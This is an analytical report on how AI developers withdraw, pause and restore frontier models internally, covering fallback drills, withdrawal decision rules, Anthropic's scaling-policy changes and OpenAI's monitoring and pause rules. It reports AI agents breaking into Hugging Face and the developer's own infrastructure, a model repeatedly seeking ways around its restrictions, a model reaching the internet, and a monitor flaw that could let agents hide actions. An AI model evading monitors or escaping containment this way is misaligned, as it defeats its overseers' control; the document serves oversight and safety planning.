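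Critical code needs an owner, a named engineer who has read it and can repair it without the newest model. If agents change 2,000 lines of critical code a week, reading the changes at 200 lines an hour takes 10 hours, or a quarter of an engineer's working week. No company would have enough engineers to do this for all its code, so it would have to limit the practice to the code that controls training, permissions and monitoring. Each part also needs a second owner in case the first is on holiday.

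Owners learn more if they have to explain the code. In *Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts*, Sankaranarayanan (2026) had two groups of novices build software with AI. One group used it freely, and the other had to explain each piece of generated code before adding it. Their software worked about equally well. Both groups then had 30 minutes to do maintenance without AI, and 77 percent of the first group failed, compared with 39 percent of the second. Experienced engineers would presumably fail less often, but a developer could use the same rule for critical code. The rule takes up the owner's time with every change, and people in a hurry will be tempted to have the model write the explanation.

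Written procedures help with jobs that nobody does by hand any more, such as grading a sample of test answers or restarting a failed training run. Sumner and Claude spent about three hours working out how to turn Zig patterns into Rust, and Claude wrote up the results as a guide for the agents. People can use a guide like that too. Procedures are easier to write than to keep correct, because they soon go out of date when nobody follows them. Someone who didn't write the procedure should carry out each one a few times a year.

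Monitors should run on a different model from the agents they watch. OpenAI's monitoring used compute equal to about 20 percent of the inference it monitored. At that rate, running a second monitor on a tenth of the traffic would add about 2 percent and keep the second monitor working and tested, though it may be weaker and miss more. Using another developer's model as the monitor has the same trade-offs as using one as a fallback.

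### A one-day drill

A developer can find out whether any of this works by taking the model away for a day. It could start with one team of 40 engineers and the automatic systems that the team relies on:

1. Tell the team which week the drill will be in but not which day, so that they can't save their difficult jobs for another day.
2. Start the replacement monitors and confirm that they work.
3. Block the newest model in the central settings at 9 a.m. and let the team switch to the fallback.
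4. Block the fallback as well at 1 p.m., with agents paused and only the monitors left running.
5. Give each code owner a real bug to fix in code that agents wrote, using a copy of the system so that a bad repair does no harm.
6. Feed the monitors some test transcripts that contain known misbehaviour, in the morning and again in the afternoon.
7. Restore access at the end of the day, or at once if a real emergency comes up.

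Asking people not to use the model isn't enough. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35 percent of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. After the researchers gave stricter warnings, about 25 percent still did. They found no cheating in later pilots, which they ran on a platform that let them record screens. A developer can block access to its own model, but it should also check for staff who switch to another company's chatbot.

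The team should record how long it took to get back to useful work, which programs failed, and whether the inventory had listed them. It should also record how many jobs people finished compared with a normal day, how long each repair took, and how many test transcripts the monitors caught. The team should log attempts to reach the blocked model too, because they show which jobs people found hardest to do without it.

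Slow work isn't a failure, since everyone expects it. The drill fails if any of these things happens:

- A monitor or reviewer stops and nobody notices, or it lets work through unchecked.
- A critical program turns out to call the model and isn't in the inventory.
- The owners of a critical system can neither repair it nor return it to an earlier working version by the end of the day.
- Someone follows a written procedure correctly and it doesn't work.
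- The replacement monitor catches fewer test transcripts than the minimum the developer set beforehand.

At the speeds in the example, the team would lose about 2 days of one engineer's work in the morning on the fallback, and about 7 days in the afternoon without AI. Time lost in switching could easily double that total on a first attempt.

A one-day drill is long enough to find forgotten callers and broken procedures, but it gives only a rough idea of staff skill. If 8 of 10 owners fix their bugs, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 44 to 97 percent. People can also put off difficult work for a day, but not for three weeks. A developer that passes the drill could later try a week with a smaller team.

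It isn't clear whether any frontier developer has run such a drill. Anthropic's study of its engineers describes some who occasionally do a task without Claude to keep their skills sharp, but this personal habit doesn't test monitors or automated systems that call the model. The June suspension was an unplanned drill for the employees it barred, and Anthropic could still publish how long they took to switch and which jobs they couldn't do.

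## Deciding to withdraw a model when doing so is costly

A good fallback model and well-practised staff make a withdrawal less disruptive, but it will usually still delay some work. Somebody has to decide whether the danger justifies the delay, often before anyone knows how serious the fault is.

### Weighing harm against delay

A simple rule is to withdraw the model if

*p* × *H* > *C*.

Withdrawing a model is worthwhile if *p*, the probability that it will cause serious harm if it stays in use, is at least *C*/*H*, where *C* is the cost of the withdrawal and *H* is the harm that the withdrawal would avoid. Both *C* and *H* can be measured in days of progress.

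The invented company that works at 1.5 times its unaided pace would lose between 1.8 and 8.4 days of progress in an 18-day withdrawal, depending on what it has left to work with. Serious harm would set it back an assumed 100 days.

| What remains | Cost in days | Lowest probability that justifies withdrawal | Strength of evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fallback model | 1.8 | 1.8% | 1.8 |
| Staff at full skill, no AI | 6 | 6% | 6.3 |
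| Staff out of practice, no AI | 8.4 | 8.4% | 9.1 |

The last column shows how many times more likely the warning sign must be with a dangerous model than with a safe one to justify withdrawal, assuming staff saw a 1 percent chance of serious harm before the sign appeared. If the company's fallback is out-of-practice staff working without AI, it needs evidence five times as strong as it would with a good fallback. At a 4 percent probability of serious harm, as estimated by its security team, the company would withdraw the model with the good fallback but keep it with the poor one, although the danger is the same.

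The more a developer depends on a model, the stronger the evidence it therefore needs to justify withdrawing it, even if everyone follows the rule honestly. Preparing a fallback saves time during a withdrawal and lets the developer act on weaker warnings.

### What the rule leaves out

The rule gives the wrong answer if the developer counts only its own losses. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and four other services. Experts told Fortune that OpenAI probably spent between $4 million and $15 million on computing to investigate. For the hypothetical developer that spends $27 million a day on research, even the higher figure equals about half a day of progress. OpenAI also lost time to pauses and new security work, but counting that time would still leave out the victims' losses.

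Suppose withdrawing a model would cost its developer 6 days, while a fault in the model would cost the developer 100 days and outsiders the equivalent of another 900. The developer should withdraw the model once the probability of a fault reaches 0.6 percent, rather than waiting for the 6 percent that would justify withdrawal if only its own losses counted.

Some harms are too large to express in days of progress. In *AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases* (2025), Greenblatt discusses capping existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster, at perhaps 0.25 percent over a company's whole lifetime. The cap doesn't depend on how much a developer would lose by complying, so it is the same for a developer that relies heavily on a model as for one that barely uses it. But a developer needs evidence that the risk is low to show that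 it meets the cap, and that evidence may not exist.

In May 2025 Anthropic tightened its protections because it could no longer make a good case that its models posed little risk of helping people make biological or chemical weapons. More than nine months and a large randomised trial later, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of the company's policy on catastrophic risks, calls this situation a "grey zone" in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026).

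Hidden misbehaviour may be even harder to assess. Greenblatt estimated the risk of scheming, in which a model pretends to share its developers' goals while pursuing others. He gave roughly a 15 percent chance that all the evidence would look quite favourable, and even then he would put the probability of scheming at around 3 percent. Lowering that to 0.25 percent would need further evidence that cut the risk about thirteenfold.

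When the evidence is this unclear, reasonable estimates of *p* might run from 1 to 10 percent. All three thresholds in the table fall within that range, so a developer could justify either decision by choosing its estimate, and the people whose work a withdrawal would delay have a reason to choose a low one.

### Whether a developer would withdraw a model it needs

Greenblatt argued in January 2025 that AI companies probably wouldn't pause even if they thought their work carried a 5 percent risk of existential catastrophe each year. He was writing about systems that outperform top human experts and could replace virtually everyone who does intellectual work. His argument runs as follows:

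1. Companies that build such a system within four years have less than a 20 percent chance of showing with high confidence that it is safe.
2. Pausing until they could show this might take many years, which would ruin them as competitors.
3. Leaders who think they are more responsible than their rivals will conclude that the world is safer if they carry on, and less responsible leaders will reason the same way.
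4. Few companies have said publicly that slowing down might ever be right, and none has firmly bound itself to do so.

He did think some companies would stop if the risk were above 50 percent, but he suspected that leaders and staff would need extreme evidence to believe it was that high. His example was a case in which earlier models had tried to escape, the next one was clearly superhuman, and nobody had a plausible solution. If he is right, an escape attempt alone might not be enough to make a company stop.

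The argument is about stopping development for years, so it applies only partly to withdrawing one model. A developer with a good fallback loses a few days, which hardly threatens its survival. The argument applies much better if every model that can do the work has the same fault, because the withdrawal then lasts until someone fixes the fault.

OpenAI's behaviour in 2026 is the best evidence on the other side. After the Hugging Face break-in, it stopped frontier models from running code in its research clusters, and in a separate case it paused internal deployment of an experimental model. On 7 August it paused the internal work on its new Astra model that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

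The Astra decision is the most informative of these. Astra had no part in the break-in, and OpenAI said only that it "cannot rule out" that the model had reached the company's Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI still gave up some use of its strongest model while its rivals kept working. This refutes the simplest version of the argument, that a developer won't restrict a valuable model until it is sure the model is dangerous.

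OpenAI's pause doesn't refute Greenblatt's version, which allows for short delays. The company paused certain frontier training for only two weeks. Some Astra workloads stayed paused for longer, but staff still had the older GPT-5.6 Sol and had probably not come to depend much on Astra. If Willison's guess about the spending figures is right, they had had Astra for only a couple of weeks.

The pauses are also less informative because OpenAI made them within weeks of a public break-in, when carrying on unchanged could have driven away customers and brought in regulators. OpenAI's pauses that summer were a much easier test than withdrawing a model for months when most staff relied on it, the fallback was much weaker, and outsiders had not seen the evidence.

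### Pressure from rivals

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, shows how competition can weaken a promise. The first version, from September 2023, committed the company to pause training or delay deployment whenever its safety measures fell behind its models' capabilities. Version 3.0, released on 24 February 2026, removed that general commitment.

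A narrower pledge remains. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company promises to delay development and deployment as needed in two situations:

- It has a clear lead, and it can't yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The pledge ends if it loses the lead.
- All competitors with comparable models can make such an argument, and Anthropic's own safety measures are weaker than theirs.

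Both situations involve "highly capable" models, meaning models that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or that have plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress. METR's estimate for October 2026, of progress about twice as fast with AI responsible for most of the acceleration, looks close to the second test. But Amodei has said that leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic would seldom have a clear lead. Outside these two situations, Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing.

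The old pledge was weaker than many people thought. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that its second version already let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent ones. In their view, the main change is that Anthropic now starts from weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if others do the same or if it is clearly ahead. Previously, it started from strong future safeguards that it could relax if others didn't follow.

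Anthropic's main reason is that one company can't control the total risk. If it stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and it would lose its ability to do safety research. One executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Karnofsky adds that some companies not far behind would treat a pause as an opportunity. He also thinks a company pausing alone in the grey zone would seem to be crying wolf.

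His other reason concerns the pressure that the old policy created. Declaring that a model had crossed certain thresholds could have forced Anthropic to pause, and he describes "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that its models lacked the relevant capabilities or that its safeguards were on track. He doesn't think the company made unreasonable judgements, but the pressure worried him. In the decision rule, a high *C* can lower the estimate of *p*, so *C* is counted twice.

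The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, would rather Anthropic abandon its promise openly than break it quietly later, but he objects that people had relied on it. He quotes Oliver Habryka, who says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company like a sailor tied to a mast. In thezvi's view, endorsing the logic of a race also makes other companies less willing to make sacrifices, and companies could use their rivals' behaviour as an excuse for going ahead at almost any level of risk.

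Williams and Freund also worry that Anthropic gave up a useful way to show that it takes the danger seriously. A company is more convincing when it stops work at great expense than when it reports an unacceptable risk and carries on. They still think honesty about the constraints is better than a pledge that nobody would keep.

Coordination between developers could reduce the pressure. *Coordinated Pausing*, an early scheme, proposed that all frontier developers pause certain work when evaluations found sufficiently dangerous capabilities. The idea returned after the Hugging Face break-in, when leading safety experts signed a public letter calling for coordinated pacing between countries. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, told reporters it was important to start building tools to coordinate pace "across labs and across countries", according to Fortune. Amodei's legislative proposals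 would go further by letting regulators block internal use.

If rivals slow down too, a developer loses time but keeps its position relative to them. Suppose it counts a day that everyone loses as a quarter of a day lost alone. If its rivals withdraw comparable models at the same time, a 6-day delay then counts as 1.5 days, and the threshold falls from 6 to 1.5 percent.

Coordination is harder to arrange for internal use than for public releases. Karnofsky notes that Anthropic can't easily find out what safeguards its competitors have, or even how capable their internal models are. A rival could announce a withdrawal but keep the model running for its best researchers. Coordination also helps little if only one company's model has the fault, since its rivals have no safety reason to slow down.

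### Keeping the cost from deciding the matter

A developer can give the people who would bear the delay less influence over the decision to withdraw a model. One option is to set the triggers for withdrawal before anyone knows what it would disrupt. OpenAI had done this in its Preparedness Framework, which committed it to pausing development of a model that reached the Critical level. When Astra approached that level in August, the company had already accepted that a pause could be justified.

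A fixed trigger doesn't remove the pressure that Karnofsky described, because people can still argue about whether the model has reached it. A reluctant company may never accept that it has shown the model to be dangerous, so a trigger that applies when the company cannot rule out danger is much harder to argue away. Capability thresholds are also difficult to define. Anthropic revised its threshold for automated research in April 2026 and again in July, and acknowledged that it had "proven difficult to operationalize".

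Triggers based on behaviour may work better for withdrawals than triggers based on capability. A company can check its logs to see whether an agent entered a system without permission, which is easier than judging whether a model could replace a research department. The consequence should also be no larger than the danger requires. A trigger that moves one kind of work to a fallback puts less pressure on the people assessing the risk than one that stops the whole company for an unknown time. But a company can rewrite its own triggers, and The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* called commercial pressure the real test of OpenAI's triggers.

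Another option is to give the decision to someone who isn't responsible for the delayed work. A head of research whose training run would slip by a month has a conflict of interest. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, make the final decision on risk reports and the plans that follow from them. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve a report if it relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models pose similar risks. These people are further from any single project, but the chief executive is still responsible for the company's progress.

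Outside reviewers are more independent but slower. Anthropic asks them to comment on a risk report within 30 days, which is longer than the 18-day withdrawal in the example. They could still help set the triggers or check past decisions. Someone who loses nothing from a withdrawal may also order one too readily, so the developer should record unnecessary withdrawals as well as late ones.

Approvals that expire address a different problem, people's tendency to leave a working system alone. For example, permission to use a model for each kind of work could end after 30 days unless a named person renews it with current evidence. If nobody renews it, the model is withdrawn from that work. Anthropic's risk reports, which it publishes every three to six months, are probably the nearest existing practice, but permission to use a model doesn't end if a report is late.

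Renewal can easily become a formality. If letting an approval expire would stop half the company's work, the person in charge will almost certainly renew it. Approvals that expire therefore work better for new or unusually risky uses, which the company can still do without, than for uses it already depends on. Staggering the expiry dates would also help, because one refusal would then affect only one kind of work.

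The last option is to pause by default while the facts are unclear. Suppose the company with skilled staff and no fallback sees a 3 percent chance of serious harm. The expected harm from carrying on is 3 days, while withdrawing the model for the full 18 days would lose the company 6 days, so under the simple rule it should carry on.

But the company could also stop using the model for one day while it investigates, losing a third of a day. If that day gives a reliable answer, the company needs the other 17 days of withdrawal in only 3 percent of cases, so the expected loss is about half a day, which is much better than either of the other choices. This option only works if an investigation can settle the question quickly, which may be possible for an unauthorised connection but isn't for scheming.

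### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

OpenAI announced a default of this kind on 18 August 2026. Its monitoring system starts with classifiers that inspect a model's internal activity at every token it produces. They pass possible problems to more powerful automated investigators, which check the model's actions and available reasoning for signs such as unauthorised access, data theft or attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting a concern.

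If the system identifies a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it sends a highest-priority alert to the safety, security and research teams. They have another 30 minutes to determine conclusively that the alert is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

The rule combines a fixed trigger with a default of pausing, so the teams don't have to prove that the model is dangerous or estimate *p*. The research team takes part so that the people who would bear the delay have a voice. To keep the activity running, they have to show that it is safe, and doubt about whether the model is dangerous is not enough. Because there is a deadline, they also can't keep it running by asking for more analysis.

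The rule allows up to an hour between the first sign of trouble and the pause, and an agent can do a lot of damage in that time if nothing else contains it. OpenAI says it "expects" a pause, which is weaker than having software stop the activity automatically when time runs out. For models at least as capable as Sol, the monitoring requirement covers reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards) and evaluations that involve tools. It also covers all use of Astra with tools. The announcement gave no figures for how often such alerts occur or how many end in a pause.

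Pausing one activity also delays a company far less than withdrawing a model. If an activity that produces 1 percent of the company's output stops for a day, the company loses 0.01 days of progress. If the harm would be as bad as losing 100 days of progress, a pause is worthwhile once the probability of harm reaches 1 in 10,000. A developer can therefore tolerate many false alarms, as long as each one stops only a little work.

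### False alarms

Most alerts can be false even if the detector is good, because real violations are rare. Suppose a developer monitors 100,000 agent sessions a week, of which 10 involve a real violation. Its detector catches 9 of these and wrongly flags one in every thousand safe sessions. That produces 9 real alerts and about 100 false ones, so only about 8 percent are real.

If the teams clear 80 of the false alerts in time, they pause 29 sessions, 20 of them unnecessarily. Losing 20 sessions out of 100,000 hardly matters, but checking 109 alerts at half an hour each takes each responding team about 55 hours a week. If the detector wrongly flagged one safe session in a hundred, each team would need about 500 hours a week, or more than 12 full-time people.

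People who see mostly false alarms may start to dismiss alerts without checking them properly. The developer can test for this by inserting known violations and by having someone outside the research team recheck a sample of the alerts that the teams cleared. It could also make the detector less sensitive, but it should first work out how many real violations the detector would then miss. Otherwise, if it considers only the lost work, it will end up setting the sensitivity to avoid delays.

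Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported OpenAI's warning that Astra's safeguards might mistakenly flag legitimate activity. This could slow, pause or stop users' tasks, including long-running agent tasks and work unrelated to cybersecurity.

A single error could also make the monitor flag thousands of sessions at once, for example if an update causes it to misread a common command. Following the rule strictly would then stop much of the company's work, and managers would be tempted to suspend the rule for everyone. It would be safer to agree beforehand to cut off the affected agents' tools and move urgent jobs to the fallback until someone finds the error.

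The 30-minute rule determines when to pause an activity, but several confirmed violations may indicate a fault in the model itself. Suppose staff begin with a 1 percent estimate that the model has such a fault, and each independent violation is three times as likely with the fault as without it. The estimate rises to 2.9 percent after one violation, 8.3 percent after two and 21 percent after three. If the fault would cause the 100 days of harm in the example, the company would withdraw the model after the first violation if it had a good fallback. It would wait for the second if it had only skilled staff working without AI, and for the third if those staff were out of practice.

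## Carrying out a withdrawal and restoring use

After deciding to withdraw a model, a developer has to stop the right jobs, keep the others running and decide what must change before restoring it. OpenAI did this three times in 2026. It first withdrew a research model from a small group of users. It then cut off code execution and internet access for frontier models in its research clusters. Finally, for 11 days, it stopped training its most capable models and using them with tools. The company has described the repairs in some detail but has said much less about what it lost through the interruptions.

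### A research model with few users

Around May 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture in geometry. The company had built the model to work by itself for very long periods and was letting a limited number of staff use it under monitoring. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the company paused access because the model often kept looking for ways around its restrictions where earlier models would have given up.

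The pause applied to that one model. OpenAI mentioned no restriction on any other, so users could presumably go back to the models they had used before. It did not say when the pause began, how long it lasted or what it cost. Limited access had resumed several weeks before OpenAI disclosed the case on 20 July.

Before restoring access, OpenAI wrote new tests based on the failures it had seen and trained the model to remember its instructions better during long tasks. It also built a monitor that reviews whole sessions instead of single actions. For example, opening a folder, copying a file and starting a message are each ordinary actions, but together they could send confidential data out of the company. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who can resume it if the alarm looks false. This is a weakness if nobody else checks the user's decisions, because the user wants the job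 finished.

OpenAI then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, with the new safeguards on. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the misses to be low-severity. A replay like this is a sensible condition for restoring use, because it tests the repair against the problem that caused the withdrawal. But the evidence is thin, because OpenAI gave no counts and the model doesn't always repeat the same action when staff rerun a situation. One of the misses that OpenAI judged low-severity was a command that would have ended every process the model had permission to end on that machine, and it did no harm only because it timed out.

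A replay is also weaker evidence when the set of cases is small. A monitor that catches all 20 cases in a replay could still miss up to about 14 percent of similar cases in future. The evidence is weaker still if engineers saw those 20 cases while designing the monitor. To keep some test cases unseen, a developer can set them aside at the start and show them to the monitoring team only after the monitor is finished.

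OpenAI made the first version of the safeguards deliberately conservative, then adjusted them so they would interrupt legitimate work less. By 20 July, it had seen no serious attempt to get around the safeguards since access resumed.

### Staged internal release

This model was easier to withdraw because few people had it. There were few users to notify, and few of them could have built their daily work around it. The records of what it had done were also short enough to check.

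Suppose 50 people each run 10 sessions a day with a new model for 20 working days, which makes 10,000 sessions. If an automatic scan flags 1 percent of them and a person needs 10 minutes to check each flagged session, the check takes about 17 hours. With 5,000 people, it would take almost 1,700 hours, or about 42 weeks of one person's work. A company with that many users would have to assign many people to the check or leave part of it undone.

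The drawback is that a small group takes longer to run into a rare fault. A fault that shows up once in 10,000 sessions has a 63 percent chance of appearing during the small group's four weeks. With 5,000 users it would almost certainly appear on the first day, but by then the whole company would have the model. To manage this trade-off, a developer can widen access in steps, for example from 50 people to 500 and then to everyone, and take each step only after a set number of sessions without a serious violation.

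Developers can also release a model in stages, adding permissions gradually. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a policy post of 18 November, separates research, internal deployment and external deployment. According to IT Home (2026), a Chinese technology site, the post acknowledges that risk rises during internal deployment, because staff can then give the model access to the wider internet, Slack, the company's code and its internal systems. Granting these permissions one at a time would show which one causes problems, and staff would get used to working without those not yet granted.

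Anthropic stages internal use mainly by time and purpose. Its two-week rule keeps a new model out of capability research while safety work goes ahead, and in November the company delayed the full internal deployment of one model. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) quotes an Anthropic spokesperson as saying that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and reports a debate at Anthropic and OpenAI about reserving future frontier models for internal use. Models reserved in this way would never go through the checks that come before a public release, so the internal stages would have to catch every problem.

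### The stop after the Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI's next withdrawal was much broader. After its agents broke into Hugging Face during a security evaluation, the company discovered that agents had also compromised its own research infrastructure. On 20 July, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company shut down the service that supplied containers for training. A container is a closed-off space on a server where a program, such as code written by a model, can run.

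The company stopped frontier models from running in its research clusters for any job that could execute code or use tools with internet access. This also interrupted training, because many reinforcement learning tasks involve running code.

OpenAI separately withdrew one of the models involved, an internal research prototype that it had never meant to release. It "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted" the prototype from research access, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face model evaluation security incident* (2026). This is the clearest case of a developer withdrawing a whole model. Nobody can load the encrypted weights without the key, but investigators can still recover them to reproduce what happened, which deletion would have prevented. Because no release was planned, the withdrawal also put no product at risk.

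There is no single answer to how long the rest of the stop lasted, because work came back at different times:

- OpenAI restored a restricted way to run code "fairly quickly", in the company's words, and then decided workload by workload what could resume.
- Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release stopped for two weeks.
- The largest planned run restarted on 28 August, more than five weeks after the container service shut down.
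- On 1 September the company was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

Workloads had to meet stricter requirements before they could resume. Any job that ran code written by a model needed stronger isolation from the rest of the system. OpenAI also arranged its networks so that breaking into one workload or service should not be enough to reach the internet, and began continuously testing these barriers with simulated attacks. Some workloads could resume unchanged in the new environment, but engineers had to modify others first.

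Work on Astra had to meet the strictest requirements, and a significant number of its workloads were still waiting to move in mid-August. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work first. The company needs that work to find out whether the model is safe enough for the rest to return, so delaying it would have lengthened the withdrawal.

### What the restrictions cost

OpenAI did not quantify the "great cost and delays" that its new security standards had caused. It gave a figure only for monitoring overhead, which was roughly 20 percent of the monitored inference and varied substantially between training and evaluation workloads.

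The 20 percent is a share of the monitored inference, not of all the company's computing. If a developer monitors a third of its inference, the overhead is about 7 percent of all its inference. The monitored work would lose a larger share of its capacity. With a fixed set of 1,200 servers, 200 would be used for monitoring and 1,000 would be left for the work, which is a sixth less capacity.

OpenAI also published a rare measurement of how researchers respond to losing a model. The July shutdown sharply reduced the computing used for reinforcement learning while teams rebuilt their workflows for the new environment. In the week after the company restricted Astra further on 7 August, the number of graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that run AI models) assigned to Astra-class models in the workloads OpenAI analysed fell by another 59.2 percent. The number assigned to other models rose by 17.2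 percent, offsetting about 85 percent of the fall.

On these percentages, if Astra's allocation before the restriction is counted as 1, it fell by 0.592, and other models gained 85 percent of that, or 0.503. That gain was a rise of 17.2 percent, so the other models must have started with about 2.9. Astra therefore had roughly a quarter of the total allocation before the restriction, and the total fell by only about 2 percent.

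Researchers apparently switched quickly, which supports the view that a developer with other models can withdraw one without leaving its computers idle. The restriction displaced about 15 percent of total capacity, and researchers found another use for about 13 of those 15 percentage points. But the replacement experiments may have contributed less to research progress. OpenAI did not estimate their value, but if they were half as valuable as the original ones, the real loss was close to 9 percent.

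The week before the restriction was also an unusual baseline for research, because most of the Astra computing between 20 July and 6 August went to testing the security improvements. A comparison with early July would probably show a larger loss.

None of this covers the coding agents that researchers use for their own work. Before June, agents in OpenAI's research organisation ran for less time in total than people worked. By mid-August, they were running for 3.1 eight-hour days for each day of human work. Most researchers therefore seem to have kept their agents during these weeks, and for them the stop was less disruptive than the word "pause" suggests. However, agent use could have dipped in late July and recovered by mid-August.

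### Eleven days in September

On 20 September an OpenAI research model still in training gained limited internet access because of a configuration error. The company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models, and stopped using them internally with tools. It resumed on 1 October.

Reports disagree about the date of the incident. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, a Reuters story, gives 2 September. But The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's count of 11 days, and 11 days before 1 October is 20 September. Chinese summaries of OpenAI's November post also give 20 September. The date in the Reuters story is probably a typo for 20 September.

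The public heard about the pause several days after it began. Teknisk Ukeblad's *OpenAI stanser trening av de nyeste KI-modellene*, a Norwegian news agency report, dated the decision to Friday 25 September, hours after the company had disclosed that agents had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* linked the two events in its headline. OpenAI later gave the research model's internet access as the reason. The company may have stopped some work on 20 September and the rest a few days later, in which case part of the research stopped for less than 11 days. A developer could prevent this confusion by publishing the trigger and the start time for each group of workloads.

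OpenAI said it would not resume until it was confident in additional safeguards, and that it expected to need more pauses as the technology developed. It didn't list what kept running, but the restriction covered only its most capable models, so older ones were presumably available for other work. Training later resumed without internet access. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reported that the company means to keep access blocked until it has adequate safeguards.

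OpenAI rebuilt its research systems after July, but within two months their isolation failed again, and another model reached the internet in the September incident. The access was limited, however, and ifeng, a Chinese news site, reported that OpenAI's monitoring system detected the behaviour. The summer's conditions for restoring use seem to have been good enough to catch a violation but not to prevent one.

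### Using AI agents to test the repairs

During the repairs, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments and report how they did it. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, describes these testers as the company's strongest models. After July the company had kept a few services, such as logging and authentication, connected to the outside. The agents found weaknesses in almost all of them. OpenAI then patched software, tightened network restrictions and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems.

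The testing used a vast amount of computing power, according to Business Standard, though OpenAI published no figure. A developer planning a withdrawal can easily overlook this demand and assume that the model's servers will be free for other research, when some may be needed for the repair.

A developer may also depend on its strongest models to make those same models safe to use. If it withdraws them completely, it has to test its barriers with weaker models, which may miss flaws that a stronger one would find. OpenAI appears to have made an exception for this testing. That is reasonable if the testing machines are well isolated, but the testing is dangerous because the agents' task is to escape.

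The developer also has to trust the agents to report everything they find. It can check this by planting weaknesses that only a few engineers know about. Suppose the agents report 18 of 20 planted weaknesses and another 45 that nobody knew of. If the unknown ones are about as easy to find as the planted ones, there were probably about 50, so about 5 are still unreported. This estimate is likely too low, because engineers can only plant the kinds of weakness they can think of, and those are probably easier to find.

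OpenAI reported that the agents found no trivial way to reach the internet while hiding from its monitors. However, The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that METR and Redwood Research, in a pilot review earlier in the year, had found several flaws in OpenAI's internal systems. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

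OpenAI doesn't appear to have announced a fourth pause by late November. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reported on 24 November that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had announced a general halt, although staff at both were debating whether to stop training stronger models. Anthropic had temporarily suspended some tests that gave its models internet access.

### Cutting capabilities before models

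In July, OpenAI restricted what models could do before it dealt with particular models. This order makes sense because staff may not know at first which model is at fault. Several models took part in the Hugging Face break-in, and shutting down one container service stopped them all from running code in training, without anyone having to find each model and its variants.

Withdrawing some of a model's capabilities rather than the whole model also lets more work continue. If engineers lose code execution for the first day but keep text answers, they can still ask the model to explain an error or draft a function, then run the code themselves. Anthropic did not have this option in June because the government order named two models, not the tools they used.

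Cutting by capability has the disadvantage of also affecting models without the fault. A fallback model can't replace a coding agent if it has lost the same tools, so the first hours of a withdrawal may disrupt work more than the later days do. The developer should therefore narrow the cut as soon as it knows which models have the fault, and restore the fallback's tools first.

For some faults, removing the model's tools is not enough. A developer that suspects a model of deliberately writing weaknesses into code has to withdraw the whole model at once, including text-only use, because a person who copies the model's text into a program can do the same damage as an agent.

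### Freezing new uses and stopping agents

The next step is to block new uses of the model, including new users, permissions, automatic callers and variants trained from it. Otherwise the list of workloads keeps growing while staff work through it. OpenAI's research agents worked less than one day for each human working day before June, and 3.1 days by mid-August. If that growth was steady, use rose by at least 11 percent a week, and a list made on Monday would have missed about a tenth of the work by the following Monday.

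An agent that is already running may be halfway through moving files or changing a database when the order comes, and stopping it there could leave the system in a worse state than letting it finish. But waiting gives a misbehaving agent more time to do harm. A workable rule is to let an agent complete its current step only if it has shown no sign of the fault and the step can't affect anything outside its own workspace, and to stop all other agents immediately.

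Stopping the model doesn't stop everything the agent has started. If it launched a program on a server an hour ago, that program will go on running after the model falls silent. A safe order for each agent is:

1. Cut its network connections, so that nothing more can leave.
2. Stop the model's output.
3. Freeze the container, which halts the agent's programs and preserves their state.
4. Copy the files and logs to a place the agent couldn't reach.
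5. Decide whether a person or a fallback model can finish the job.

OpenAI has since built a central system for the second step, called the Control Room. According to ifeng, it tracks running jobs and can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. The servers that run the models enforce the stop, so it works even if a research team hasn't written its own shutdown code. When monitoring detects that a model has bypassed its restrictions and reached the live internet, the system alerts the security team and pauses the job automatically. This removes the wait under the 30-minute rule, at least for this kind of violation.

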